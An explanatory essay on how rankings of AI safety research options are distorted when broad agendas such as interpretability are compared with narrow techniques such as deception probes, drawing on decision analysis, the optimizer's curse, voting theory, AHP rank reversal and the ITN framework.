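# Granularity mismatch in rankings of AI safety interventions

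## What it means to compare a broad agenda with a specific technique

AI safety covers many kinds of research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They compete for the same money and people, so funders, AI companies and research groups rank them by priority. The entries in these rankings often differ in scope. One may be a whole field of study, and the next a method that a small team could try in a few months. Granularity mismatch means ranking such entries as if they were units of the same kind. An entry's position can then depend on how broadly someone defined it, as well as on the merit of the work.

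A funder might, for instance, have to rank these five:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer
- probes that detect deception: small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) for signs that it is misleading someone
- dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help to cause large-scale harm
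- tests for biological-weapons capability
- debate, in which AI models argue against each other and a person judges who has the better case

Each of the five is an option, meaning anything a funder could rank or fund. Interpretability is an agenda, a broad research programme that contains many possible projects. A deception probe is a technique, a specific method that one project could test.

Some of these options contain others. Tests for biological-weapons capability are one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, and most researchers would count probes as a tool of interpretability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. Interpretability, together with explainability and transparency, is a category with seven sub-areas. Debate is one of five sub-areas of scalable oversight (supervising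 AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability are one of four sub-areas of domain-specific evaluation. Experts rated only the sub-areas, so their ratings did not compare interpretability with its own parts.

Even careful maps of AI safety research differ in which areas they place techniques under. O'Brien and colleagues give linear probes as an example of "control mechanisms for untrusted models", a category they file under robustness. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), in *Pragmatic interpretability*, lists probing among interpretability's lightweight tools. The same catalogue, in *Evals* (2025), makes evaluations a top-level section and lists tests for biological and chemical weapons knowledge as one entry inside it.

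Suppose the funder ranks interpretability first and deception probes fourth. A grant for a probe project then funds both the first and the fourth priority. The ranking may mean that other interpretability work is more valuable than probes, in which case the probe project should wait. Or it may mean only that interpretability as a whole is worth more than one part of it, which is no argument against the probe project.

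### Breadth, detail and assumed resources

Breadth is how much an option includes. People often call broad options "abstract", but that word can also mean far from anything a person can perceive. The linguist Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, separates these two properties. "Tree" and "black oak" are equally concrete, in an example Bolognesi takes from earlier work on metaphor, but "black oak" is the narrower category. Bolognesi studies single words, and only the distinction carries over to research options. Hardware and infrastructure security concerns physical machines but is a whole category in the map by O'Brien and colleagues, while debate is a single method that nobody can touch. Judging breadth by how tangible the work sounds would wrongly make debate the broader option.

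Breadth can vary a great deal even when the compilers of a list aim at a single unit. In the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, that unit is the "research agenda". The review has about 70 agendas, ranging from the tightly organised Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", which the reviewers call enormous and leaderless. The team split and merged many agendas. They spent only about two hours on each entry, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025). This is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, but a ballot made from its entries would give one line each to a sprawling field and to one team's project.

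A broad agenda stays just as broad whether a funder describes it in ten words or ten pages. In the descriptions that O'Brien and colleagues showed to their experts, "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents", a wide area, took ten words, and "Retrieval-augmented pre-training", a fairly specific technique, took twelve. Iterated distillation and amplification, a single proposed method for training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones, took two long sentences. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in computational linguistics. It introduces a measure of how broad or fine-grained a text is, because most existing measures capture surface detail or sentence specificity. A funder therefore cannot remove a granularity mismatch by asking applicants for longer descriptions.

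The third difference is how much money and time people have in mind. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months across a list of research areas. It invited proposals for anything from API credits (prepaid use of an AI model) to seed funding for a new organisation. A single area on such a list can cover a very small grant or a very large one. If two people rate "interpretability", and one imagines a graduate student's compute bill while the other imagines a new institute, their scores measure different things.

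Broad entries tend to have vague descriptions and large assumed budgets, which is probably why people confuse breadth, detail and assumed resources. But correcting for one doesn't correct for the others. If the funder sets the budget at $10 million for every entry, interpretability is still a broad option, and the funder still doesn't know which interpretability projects the $10 million would buy.

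### How people turn a list into a ranking

One common method is to rate every option against several criteria. A criterion is a standard by which people score options, such as importance or cost. Multicriteria analysis gives each criterion a weight and combines the scores. The usual formula, as the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) sets it out for British officials, is a weighted sum:

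V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is the option's score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the funder gives risk reduction a weight of 0.6 and feasibility 0.4, and debate scores 50 on risk reduction and 70 on feasibility, its total is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to its manual on appraising public spending, adds a sensitivity analysis after the ranking to check how much the result depends on the inputs.

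Where no independent scale exists, the guide allows direct rating, in which the best option on a criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0, and raters place the rest in between. If a very broad option such as interpretability gets 100 on risk reduction because it is so large, every technique may score near the bottom, where raters will struggle to show the differences between them. The weights can correct for some of this. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to set each weight by the size of the gap between the worst and best levels on that criterion, and rejects weights based on how important the criterion sounds.

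O'Brien and colleagues instead multiplied the mean importance rating by the mean tractability rating, each on a scale of 1 to 5, so the highest possible score was 25.

In the simplest kind of vote, each person names a favourite or ranks the list. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) describes a more structured method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative that health organisations use widely. Experts independently judge whether each research idea is likely to meet each criterion, and the organisers pool the answers into a score between 0 and 100. A score of 80 on a single criterion means that four-fifths of the experts thought the idea was likely to meet it. It does not measure how much good they expected. A broad agenda may have an advantage under this method because an expert can answer yes if any part of it seems likely to succeed.

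A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the good done by the money spent. GiveWell (2026), which recommends grants in global health, compares every programme it evaluates with one benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people living in poverty in low-income countries. As of May 2026, it funds programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good as the benchmark for the same money. GiveWell calls its figures extremely rough, and uses them mainly to decide whether a programme meets this threshold and much less to rank the programmes that do.

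All of these methods depend on which kind of value people mean. An option's total value is all the good done by the work in it. Its average value is that total divided by everything spent on it. Its marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Cost effectiveness analysis* similarly separates average from marginal estimates, and *EA Concept* uses an old puzzle from economics to show how much the two can differ. Water keeps people alive, so its average value is high, but one more gallon is worth little to someone in a rich country who already has plenty. Diamonds are scarce, so one more is worth a lot.

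A funder mostly needs to know the marginal value of more spending, which is why effective altruists consider how neglected a problem is alongside its importance and tractability (the ITN framework). Ratings of importance are often closer to a measure of total value. O'Brien and colleagues defined importance as the reduction in severe harm from "resolving the core challenges" of a sub-area and putting the solutions to use. Their definition of tractability, the progress that an additional $10 million would bring over two years, is much closer to marginal value. A broader sub-area has more to resolve, so it could score higher on importance even if the next $10 million would achieve no more there than elsewhere. Multiplying importance by tractability would not necessarily cancel the difference.

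### Options and criteria

Criteria and options can both be broad or narrow, and people can split either, so the two are easy to confuse. In a fictional example from the Government Analysis Function's guide, officials choose a site for a crisis-response centre. The sites are the options. One objective is good transport connections, which the officials divide into road, rail and air. This kind of hierarchy, from general objectives down to specific criteria, is called a value tree. Dividing transport into three criteria changes how the officials judge every site, but not what any site includes.

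The funder could do the same with the five safety options. Splitting "reduces risk" into "reduces misuse" and "reduces loss of control" would change the criteria but leave interpretability as broad as before, whereas splitting interpretability into seven sub-areas would change the options themselves.

The distinction matters because some of the best-known evidence concerns criteria only. Splitting bias is the tendency of an objective to receive more total weight when someone divides it into more criteria. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes it to a mental shortcut in which people start by giving equal weight to everything at a branch of the value tree, then adjust towards their actual views, but not far enough. It is plausible that people who divide a budget among research options take the same shortcut, but a finding about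 weights on criteria cannot establish that they do.

### When comparing across levels is legitimate

A ranking can legitimately compare a broad option with a narrow one if it applies the same question about the same resources to both. The Government Analysis Function notes that public-sector options range from broad policies to individual water-quality projects. The safety funder might ask how much each option would reduce the chance of a catastrophe if it received another $1 million over the next two years. The answers for interpretability and deception probes would then both measure a reduction in that chance.

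A broad option such as interpretability does not specify which project the money would fund. If the funder assumes the best available project, interpretability can never rank below the probes it contains, because the money could go to a probe project. If the funder assumes a typical interpretability project, it can rank below them. Either assumption is defensible, but the entries are not comparable when raters use one assumption for some and the other for the rest. This inconsistency is hard to notice when the assumptions are not written down.

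Very large differences in cost are also a problem. In the guide's example, benefit runs from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, while cost runs up to £10 million in steps of £1,000. The cost scale is a hundred times finer than the benefit scale, and analysts cannot validly compare very cheap options with very expensive ones using these scales. The Government Analysis Function suggests assessing options within separate cost bands and then deciding each band's share of the budget, which still requires someone to weigh the bands against each other. For cost-effectiveness analysis, it suggests rescaling options to a common cost or a common effect where possible.

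Health researchers deal with breadth more directly. The method that Rudan describes sorts ideas by level before anyone scores them. A research avenue is a whole field, a research option is a programme of up to about five years, and a research question is roughly the title of one paper. (Elsewhere, "option" means anything that a funder ranks.) In AI safety, interpretability would be an avenue, a programme on detecting deception with probes would be an option, and whether one kind of probe still works on a newer model would be a question. The organisers also define the context beforehand, including the population, the time scale and how much risk the funder will accept. Rudan (2025) describes the method as a way to set priorities at every level from global to local. AI safety can use the same procedure, but the criteria do not transfer so easily, because health researchers can often use a measured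 burden of disease, while safety researchers are mostly judging harms that have not happened.

### A label for several effects

Applied to rankings, "granularity mismatch" is a label for several effects that researchers have mostly studied separately. One is splitting bias. Another is partition dependence, in which judged probabilities and allocations tend to shift with the way a field, a budget or a set of events is divided into categories. A third is the unpacking effect, in which people change their estimate of how likely an event is when someone names its parts. The fourth is purely arithmetical, because a total can grow as an option widens while the average falls. The term is not established in this sense, and it already has another use in machine learning. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) applies it to the gap between feedback on a whole sequence of actions and feedback on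 single actions when training AI agents.

Very different kinds of evidence bear on these effects. Formal theory can show how an option's rank changes when its boundaries are redrawn, whatever the subject. Philosophers and effective altruists have argued over whether causes and interventions belong in one ranking at all. Controlled experiments have tested how people respond when criteria, events or budgets are split into smaller parts, and records from companies and research agencies offer evidence on whether similar effects occur when the stakes are real. Most of this work comes from outside AI safety. Evidence from within the field is mainly surveys, ranked lists, and what funders and AI labs have published about how they choose.

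## Theory: how the boundaries of an option change its rank

Suppose an agenda, A, contains ten projects that cost $1 million each. Nine of them would each do 1 unit of good, and the tenth would do 11. A technique, B, is a single $1 million project that would do 5 units of good. We assume for now that everyone knows these numbers exactly.

| Ranked by | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 20 | 5 | A |
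| Average value per $1 million | 2 | 5 | B |
| Best single project | 11 | 5 | A |

The order changes because the average is what $1 million buys from a project picked at random, while the last row is what it could buy if the funder chose perfectly.

A's best project beats B, but this helps only a funder who can identify that project in advance. If the funder has a probability p of picking it, the expected value of $1 million spent on A is 11p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 10p, which exceeds B's 5 when p is above 0.4. The choice between A and B for the next $1 million therefore depends on whether the funder has a better than 40% chance of finding that project, which arguments about A's importance as a field don't settle.

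The total can also mislead a funder with a large budget. Spending $10 million on all of A does 20 units of good. Dropping one of A's projects at random loses 2 units on average and frees $1 million for B. Funding B adds 5 units, so the expected total is 23.

### Redrawing the boundary

When two groups of projects merge into one entry, their totals add. The new average falls between the two old averages, and the new best project is the better of the two groups' best projects. Widening an option therefore raises its total as long as the added projects do any good, and never lowers the value of its best project. It lowers the average whenever the added projects are worse on average than the original ones.

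Anyone who sets an option's boundaries can use this to change its rank. If A's supporters redefine A as the project worth 11 plus one of the others, its average rises from 2 to 6 and it beats B on all three measures, although no project has changed. If they instead list all ten projects separately, the three measures give the same ranking, because every entry is a single project and all cost the same. The project worth 11 comes first, B comes second, and the other nine tie for last.

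The order of the steps matters when a ranking mixes averages with maxima. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this problem for decision trees in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A maximum of maxima is a maximum and an average of averages is an average, but no such shortcut exists when the two are mixed. Panels of experts can easily run into this. Suppose three experts agree that A contains one project worth 11, but each has a different project in mind. If each scores A by its best project, the panel's average for A is 11. But if the panel averages the scores for each project first, each of the three favourites gets (11 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 4.3, which is less than B's 5 if the experts agree about B. A broad agenda, unlike a narrow technique, can therefore get credit for every expert's favourite project at once.

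### Picking the top of a noisy list

Real funders have only estimates. Suppose every entry on a list is equally good, and the estimate of each is right on average but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 (a common measure of spread). The highest estimate will then usually be too high, and more so on a longer list:

| Number of entries | Expected error of the highest estimate |
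|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

These figures assume normally distributed errors. If one field has 5 entries on the list and another has 20, then by luck alone the larger field will hold first place 80% of the time and, on average, eight of the top ten places.

A field with more projects can also have a real advantage. If projects differ in true value, the best of 20 will tend to be better than the best of 5, which should matter to a funder who can identify it. But splitting one project into two descriptions adds a second chance of an estimate that is too high by luck, without adding any research. The estimates alone don't show which kind of advantage a field has.

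Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the general problem its name. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out for engineering students, takes one line. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let "top" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

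V(top) − μ(top) ≥ V(top) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the top one. When the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more.

The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that 0.54 from the 0.22 in their original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is only 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time.

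Shared errors between entries also weaken the effect. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 paper, two equally good options each have an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks that option. If the errors always match, the chance of a high estimate falls to 50% and the expected disappointment disappears. Estimates for the parts of interpretability probably share errors, because many of the parts depend on the assumption that people can understand a model's internals. Dividing interpretability into 20 entries would then give it fewer than 20 independent chances of a high estimate, and the 80% figure above would move back towards 50%.

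### When the noisier option wins

Gelman points out that the curse makes a decision maker too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Noise does more harm when some options' estimates are noisier than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 interventions. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" interventions and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative intervention had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative interventions saved nearly twice as many lives.

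Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the decision maker expected before doing the analysis:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior expectation

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In the simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded interventions and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior expectation of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 if grounded and 50 if speculative. After this correction, titotal's evaluator chose grounded interventions 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time, up from about 30%. If every entry has the same α and the same prior expectation, the correction lowers the high scores but does not change the order.

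Broad entries have noisier scores than narrow ones when a ranking uses totals, and less noisy scores when it uses averages. Suppose a rater estimates an agenda's ten projects separately, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 50. The errors partly cancel in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 50/√10, or about 16. In the total, they accumulate to 50 × √10, or about 158. So a large overestimate is more likely to lift a narrow entry in a ranking by average, and a broad one in a ranking by total.

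A broad entry's smaller error doesn't necessarily make its estimate more trustworthy, because the true averages also vary less. If the true values of single projects vary independently with a spread of 100, averages of ten vary by only about 32. Independent errors shrink by the same factor, so α stays at 0.8. But if one mistaken assumption affects all ten estimates, averaging won't cancel it. With a fully shared error of 50, α for the agenda's average drops to about 0.29, so the funder should discount that average much more heavily than the estimate for a single project.

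Most raters would form a single impression of "interpretability" instead of estimating ten projects one by one. Some of the noise in their ratings comes from raters picturing different work when they read the word. This makes ratings of the broad entry noisier than ratings of a technique with a working prototype. But ratings of an untested technique can be noisier than ratings of the mature field around it, so it would be wrong to always discount the broader entry.

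The correction is hard to apply to real options. As titotal notes, nobody directly observes the spread of true values or the spread of errors, and the result also depends on how common extreme values are and how correlated the errors are. Statisticians can estimate these quantities from a large collection of similar experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) presents one such method, which can correct different experiments by different amounts. AI safety has no comparable record of predicted and actual reductions in catastrophic risk.

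The optimizer's curse itself does seem to affect comparisons between causes. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that the top-scoring option could predictably be the wrong choice in these comparisons, because the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers. Under *The best cause will disappoint you*, a commenter from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also thinks the curse is an issue, and counts it as one reason to spread money across different worldviews.

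### Votes and similar candidates

The result of a vote can depend on how the options are divided, even when there is no noise. Suppose 100 people each vote for their favourite field. Interpretability wins with 40 votes, ahead of evaluations with 35 and oversight with 25. If the organisers split interpretability into two entries and its supporters divide equally between them, each entry gets 20 votes. Evaluations then wins, and the two interpretability entries tie for last, although interpretability still has the most support overall.

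*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with a school election that worked this way. At 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. A Democrat won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans, one of them running as an independent, had about 60% of the vote between them.

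Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Plurality voting, in which each voter names a single favourite, is not independent of clones.

To see how other rules behave, suppose the same 100 people rank all three fields:

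| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | interpretability | evaluations | oversight |
| 35 | evaluations | oversight | interpretability |
| 15 | oversight | interpretability | evaluations |
| 10 | oversight | evaluations | interpretability |

Under the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, the count removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each voter's next choice. Oversight is removed first, and interpretability beats evaluations by 55 to 45. If the organisers divide interpretability into two equal entries that everyone ranks side by side, each starts with 20 first places. The count removes one of them and passes its votes to the other, then removes oversight as before, and interpretability still beats evaluations by 55 to 45.

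The Borda rule has the opposite problem to a vote for favourites. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With three fields on the ballot, evaluations win with 120 points to interpretability's 95. Suppose the organisers then add deception probes, which are part of interpretability, as a fourth entry, and all 100 voters rank probes directly below interpretability. Interpretability now wins with 195 points to evaluations' 165 because one of its parts is listed separately, even though no voter has changed their ranking of the original three fields.

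Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found only two that were independent of clones: the alternative vote and the GOCHA rule, which declares a tie whenever the leading options beat each other in a circle. Tideman proposed a third, ranked pairs, which accepts the results of head-to-head contests in order of their margins and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Ranked pairs could still fail to be independent of clones in some cases with ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) fixed this by adding a tie-breaking procedure. Berker and colleagues also list the Schulze method and Split Cycle as independent of clones.

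Independence of clones has two limits that matter for ranking research. The first is that it stops clones from changing whether their group wins, but doesn't ensure that the best clone in the group wins. In an example by Berker and colleagues, 12 voters use the alternative vote to choose among four candidates, two of them clones. One of the clones wins, although nine of the 12 voters prefer the other. A funder who used this rule might correctly choose interpretability and then fund the wrong interpretability project. Berker and colleagues show that a version of ranked pairs avoids this problem.

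The second limit is more serious for research agendas, because the parts of an agenda are often not clones. An expert may rank deception probes first, evaluations lower, and lower still tracing a model's circuits by hand, which they consider a waste of time. Once some voters rank an outside option between the parts, independence of clones guarantees nothing about what happens when the organisers split or merge them, so it doesn't make a ballot that mixes broad and narrow options fair.

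### Counting top places and averaging ratings

A published ranking makes it easy to count how many of the top ten entries belong to each field, but splitting a field into more entries can raise its count. If a field has one entry in third place, and the organisers divide it into three parts that raters score just as highly, the field then holds three of the top ten places and two other entries drop out. The map in the 2025 expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues has seven sub-areas for interpretability and four for domain-specific evaluation, so if all the sub-areas were equally good, interpretability would on average have seven top-ten places for every four held by domain-specific evaluation.

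An average rating need not change in this way. If raters give interpretability 4 out of 5 and each of its parts 4, the field's average is 4 however many parts there are. Tideman makes a similar point about approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. If no voter distinguishes between certain candidates, anyone who approves of one can approve of them all, and apart from ties, the number of such candidates doesn't affect whether one of them wins.

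Averages are only stable if the parts are alike, though. Suppose raters give two halves of a field 5 and 3, for an average of 4. If the organisers then divide the weaker half into two entries, each rated 3, the average falls to about 3.7. Weighting each part by its size would prevent this, but somebody has to choose how to measure size, and money, number of researchers and number of projects can produce different weights.

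### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

In some multicriteria methods, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. The best-known example is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). People compare options two at a time on each criterion, and the method converts their judgements into shares that add up to 1. It then combines the shares using a weight for each criterion.

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of an existing option can change which option ranks first. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) retell the example in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*. Three options, here called X, Y and Z, have scores on three equally important criteria. Then a fourth option, identical to Y, is added.

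| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result without the copy | Result with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Y ranks first until a copy of Y is added to the list, and then X ranks first. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) divides each option's score on a criterion by the sum of all the options' scores on that criterion. The copy raises the total for criterion 1, where Y is strong, from 11 to 20, so Y's share drops from 9/11 to 9/20. On criterion 2, where X is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12, so X keeps most of its share.

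Harker and Vargas defended AHP by objecting that an exact copy is not a proper new option. Dyer then gave an example in which a near-copy, scoring 8, 1 and 8, still caused the reversal. Saaty and Vargas replied more broadly that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, so a reversal isn't always a fault (reported in Mazurek and Calvo, 2025, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*).

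Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, discusses a diner who chooses steak over salmon because the cook may be incompetent. On hearing that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, the diner infers that the cook must be good and switches to salmon. This reversal makes sense because the diner learned something about the old options from the new one. The diner would still choose salmon if the frogs' legs ran out, which Schoner takes as the mark of a justified reversal. An unjustified reversal happens without any change in judgements about the existing options or criteria. For instance, someone who prefers tennis to golf might find that golf ranks first once hiking is added with the same scores as tennis.

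Another defence is that adding a copy of an option makes it less scarce and therefore less valuable. Schoner answers that if scarcity matters, it should be one of the criteria. This seems right for research funding too. Two near-identical probe projects may well be worth less together than twice the value of one, which is a reason to fund only one of them. It does not justify moving an unrelated evaluations project above both.

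Applying Schoner's test to safety research would mean checking what the raters learned. If adding deception probes to a list reminds them that interpretability already has usable tools, they may reasonably score interpretability higher, and they should keep that score after the organisers remove the probes. If the order changes only because the method recalculated its shares, the funder should ignore the change.

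Saaty and Vargas also proposed an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of the total. In the example above, Y then gets 0.70 and X gets 0.67, and adding a copy of Y changes neither score. But a broad option can still cause a reversal. Suppose we add an agenda that scores 18 on criterion 1, because it includes so much, and 1 on each of the others. Y's score on criterion 1 falls from 9/9 to 9/18. X now leads Y by 0.65 to 0.54, and the agenda itself ranks only third of the four, with 0.41.

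Weighted scores are still usable despite these reversals. Schoner argues that a criterion's "importance" in AHP is a factor for converting different scales into common units, so it has to change when the scales do. In the last example, the new agenda halved every other option's share on criterion 1, and doubling that criterion's weight puts Y back ahead of X. The problem arises when a group keeps its original weights as the list grows. Mazurek and Calvo note similar reversals in simple additive weighting and several other methods. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* concludes that rank reversal does not by itself invalidate AHP, but that users need to work out which situations it suits.

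### Distortions that need no human error

Most of these problems would arise even if the judges were perfect. Agenda A and technique B swap ranks even though everyone knows the value of every project, and interpretability loses its lead in the vote even though every voter is sincere. Schoner's analysis of AHP assumes perfectly consistent comparisons. The optimizer's curse requires estimates to contain errors, but these can be the unbiased errors that any careful forecaster makes.

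Splitting bias comes from a mental shortcut, so better training for the people doing the ranking might reduce it. To stop a divided field from splitting its vote, or a total from growing as an agenda widens, the organisers would have to change the list or the ranking rule. It is harder to say how much these effects distort actual safety rankings, because that depends on how much the options differ in true value, which nobody has measured.

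## Argument: causes and interventions in cause prioritization

People in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, have argued for years about a problem much like granularity mismatch. They call broad problems such as global health or animal welfare "causes", and specific ways to work on them, such as handing out malaria nets, "interventions". Most causes are far broader than any AI safety agenda. But deception probes are to interpretability roughly what malaria nets are to global health, so most of the reasoning applies to safety research, even though the numbers don't.

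### The ITN framework as a formula

People often apply the ITN framework informally. A stricter version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, wants to know how much good one more dollar or one more year of work would do. Because this is hard to estimate directly, it multiplies three factors that may be easier:

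- scale (importance) = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- solvability (tractability) = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Solvability was once a qualitative score, but 80,000 Hours redefined it as the expected share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. Doubling might solve 10% or more of an easy problem but only 1% of a hard one.

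Suppose that doubling the spending on any problem solves the same share of it, k, and that smaller increases solve proportionally less. One problem receives $100 million a year, and solving it would do 1,000 units of good. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it solves 0.01 × k of the problem and does 10 × k units of good. One of its sub-problems receives $2 million a year, and solving that sub-problem would do 100 units of good. An extra $1 million for the sub-problem is a 50% increase, so it does 50 × k units of good.

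| What the rater scores | Scale | Current spending | Good done by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 1,000 | $100 million | 10k |
| The sub-problem | 100 | $2 million | 50k |
| The sub-problem, with the whole problem's scale | 1,000 | $2 million | 500k |
| The sub-problem, with the whole problem's spending | 100 | $100 million | 1k |

The last two rows are mistakes. In the third, the rater counts the benefits of solving the whole problem but only the money that goes to one part of it, so the score is ten times too high. In the fourth, the rater makes the opposite mistake, so a neglected sub-problem looks fifty times less valuable than it is.

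80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and its scoring system gives some idea of how much a mismatch matters. Every two points represent a factor of ten, and 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when it scores at least four points higher. The true gap between the sub-problem and the whole is a factor of five, or 1.4 points, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call. Using the wrong problem's scale increases the gap to a factor of 50, or 3.4 points.

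In AI safety, a rater would make this mistake by crediting deception probes with preventing all deception while counting only the money spent on probes. That would leave out spending on other work that helps prevent deception, such as evaluations and changes to training. The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues at least asked about importance and tractability for the same sub-area.

### When a part outranks the whole

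Even without a mistake, the sub-problem scores 50k and the problem that contains it scores 10k. This is odd, because money given to the larger problem could be spent on the sub-problem.

This happens because the 10k is an average. The formula for the whole problem assumes that new money will spread across the problem's parts in the same proportions as existing money. Of an extra $1 million, $20,000 would go to the sub-problem, where money does 50k of good per $1 million. The other $980,000 would go to the rest of the problem, where the rate is only about 9.2k. Together they do 10k of good. A funder who would put the whole $1 million into the sub-problem should give the broad problem a solvability of 5k instead of k, which makes the two entries tie.

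Narrowness alone doesn't raise a score. If someone cut the whole problem into ten identical parts, each would be worth 100 units and receive $10 million, so each would score 10k, the same as the whole. Parts score higher when someone picked them because they looked good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, giving the example that fighting malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. It sees nothing wrong with that finding, but cautions that comparing a broad problem with a narrow one can mislead.

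A broader definition can inflate a score too. Suppose somebody widens the original problem to include a goal worth 999,000 units that nobody funds and nobody knows how to reach. The scale rises a thousandfold, to 1,000,000, while spending stays at $100 million. An extra $1 million would still pay for the same work as before, so solvability should fall a thousandfold, leaving the score at 10k. But some effective altruists use a rule of thumb that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. A rater who follows it will lower solvability only a hundredfold, and the score will rise to 100k. AI safety seems especially prone to this error, since "making advanced AI go well" can include goals that nobody yet knows how to work on.

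### Objections to the formula

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, objects that the middle terms of the formula cancel, so any other quantity could take their place. The formula also breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because the first dollar is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that a problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That assumption also limits how neglected a very narrow option can look.

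A draft from October 2025, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, defends the formula by treating it as the chain rule from calculus:

dG/d$ = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/d$

G is the good done, P is the share of the problem solved, and R is resources. Each factor can change as spending grows, so the formula doesn't have to assume diminishing returns. Writing it this way also makes the tenfold error easy to see. P cancels only if it is a share of the same problem in both places it appears, and in the third row of the table it isn't.

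A further point in *Against neglectedness* matters more for options of unequal breadth. Returns should diminish more slowly in a bigger problem, because it has more easy work to get through. The essay contrasts building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. The same $100 million could use up most of the good opportunities in schistosomiasis but barely make a start on global governance, so a spending figure doesn't show how crowded an option is unless one also knows how broad it is.

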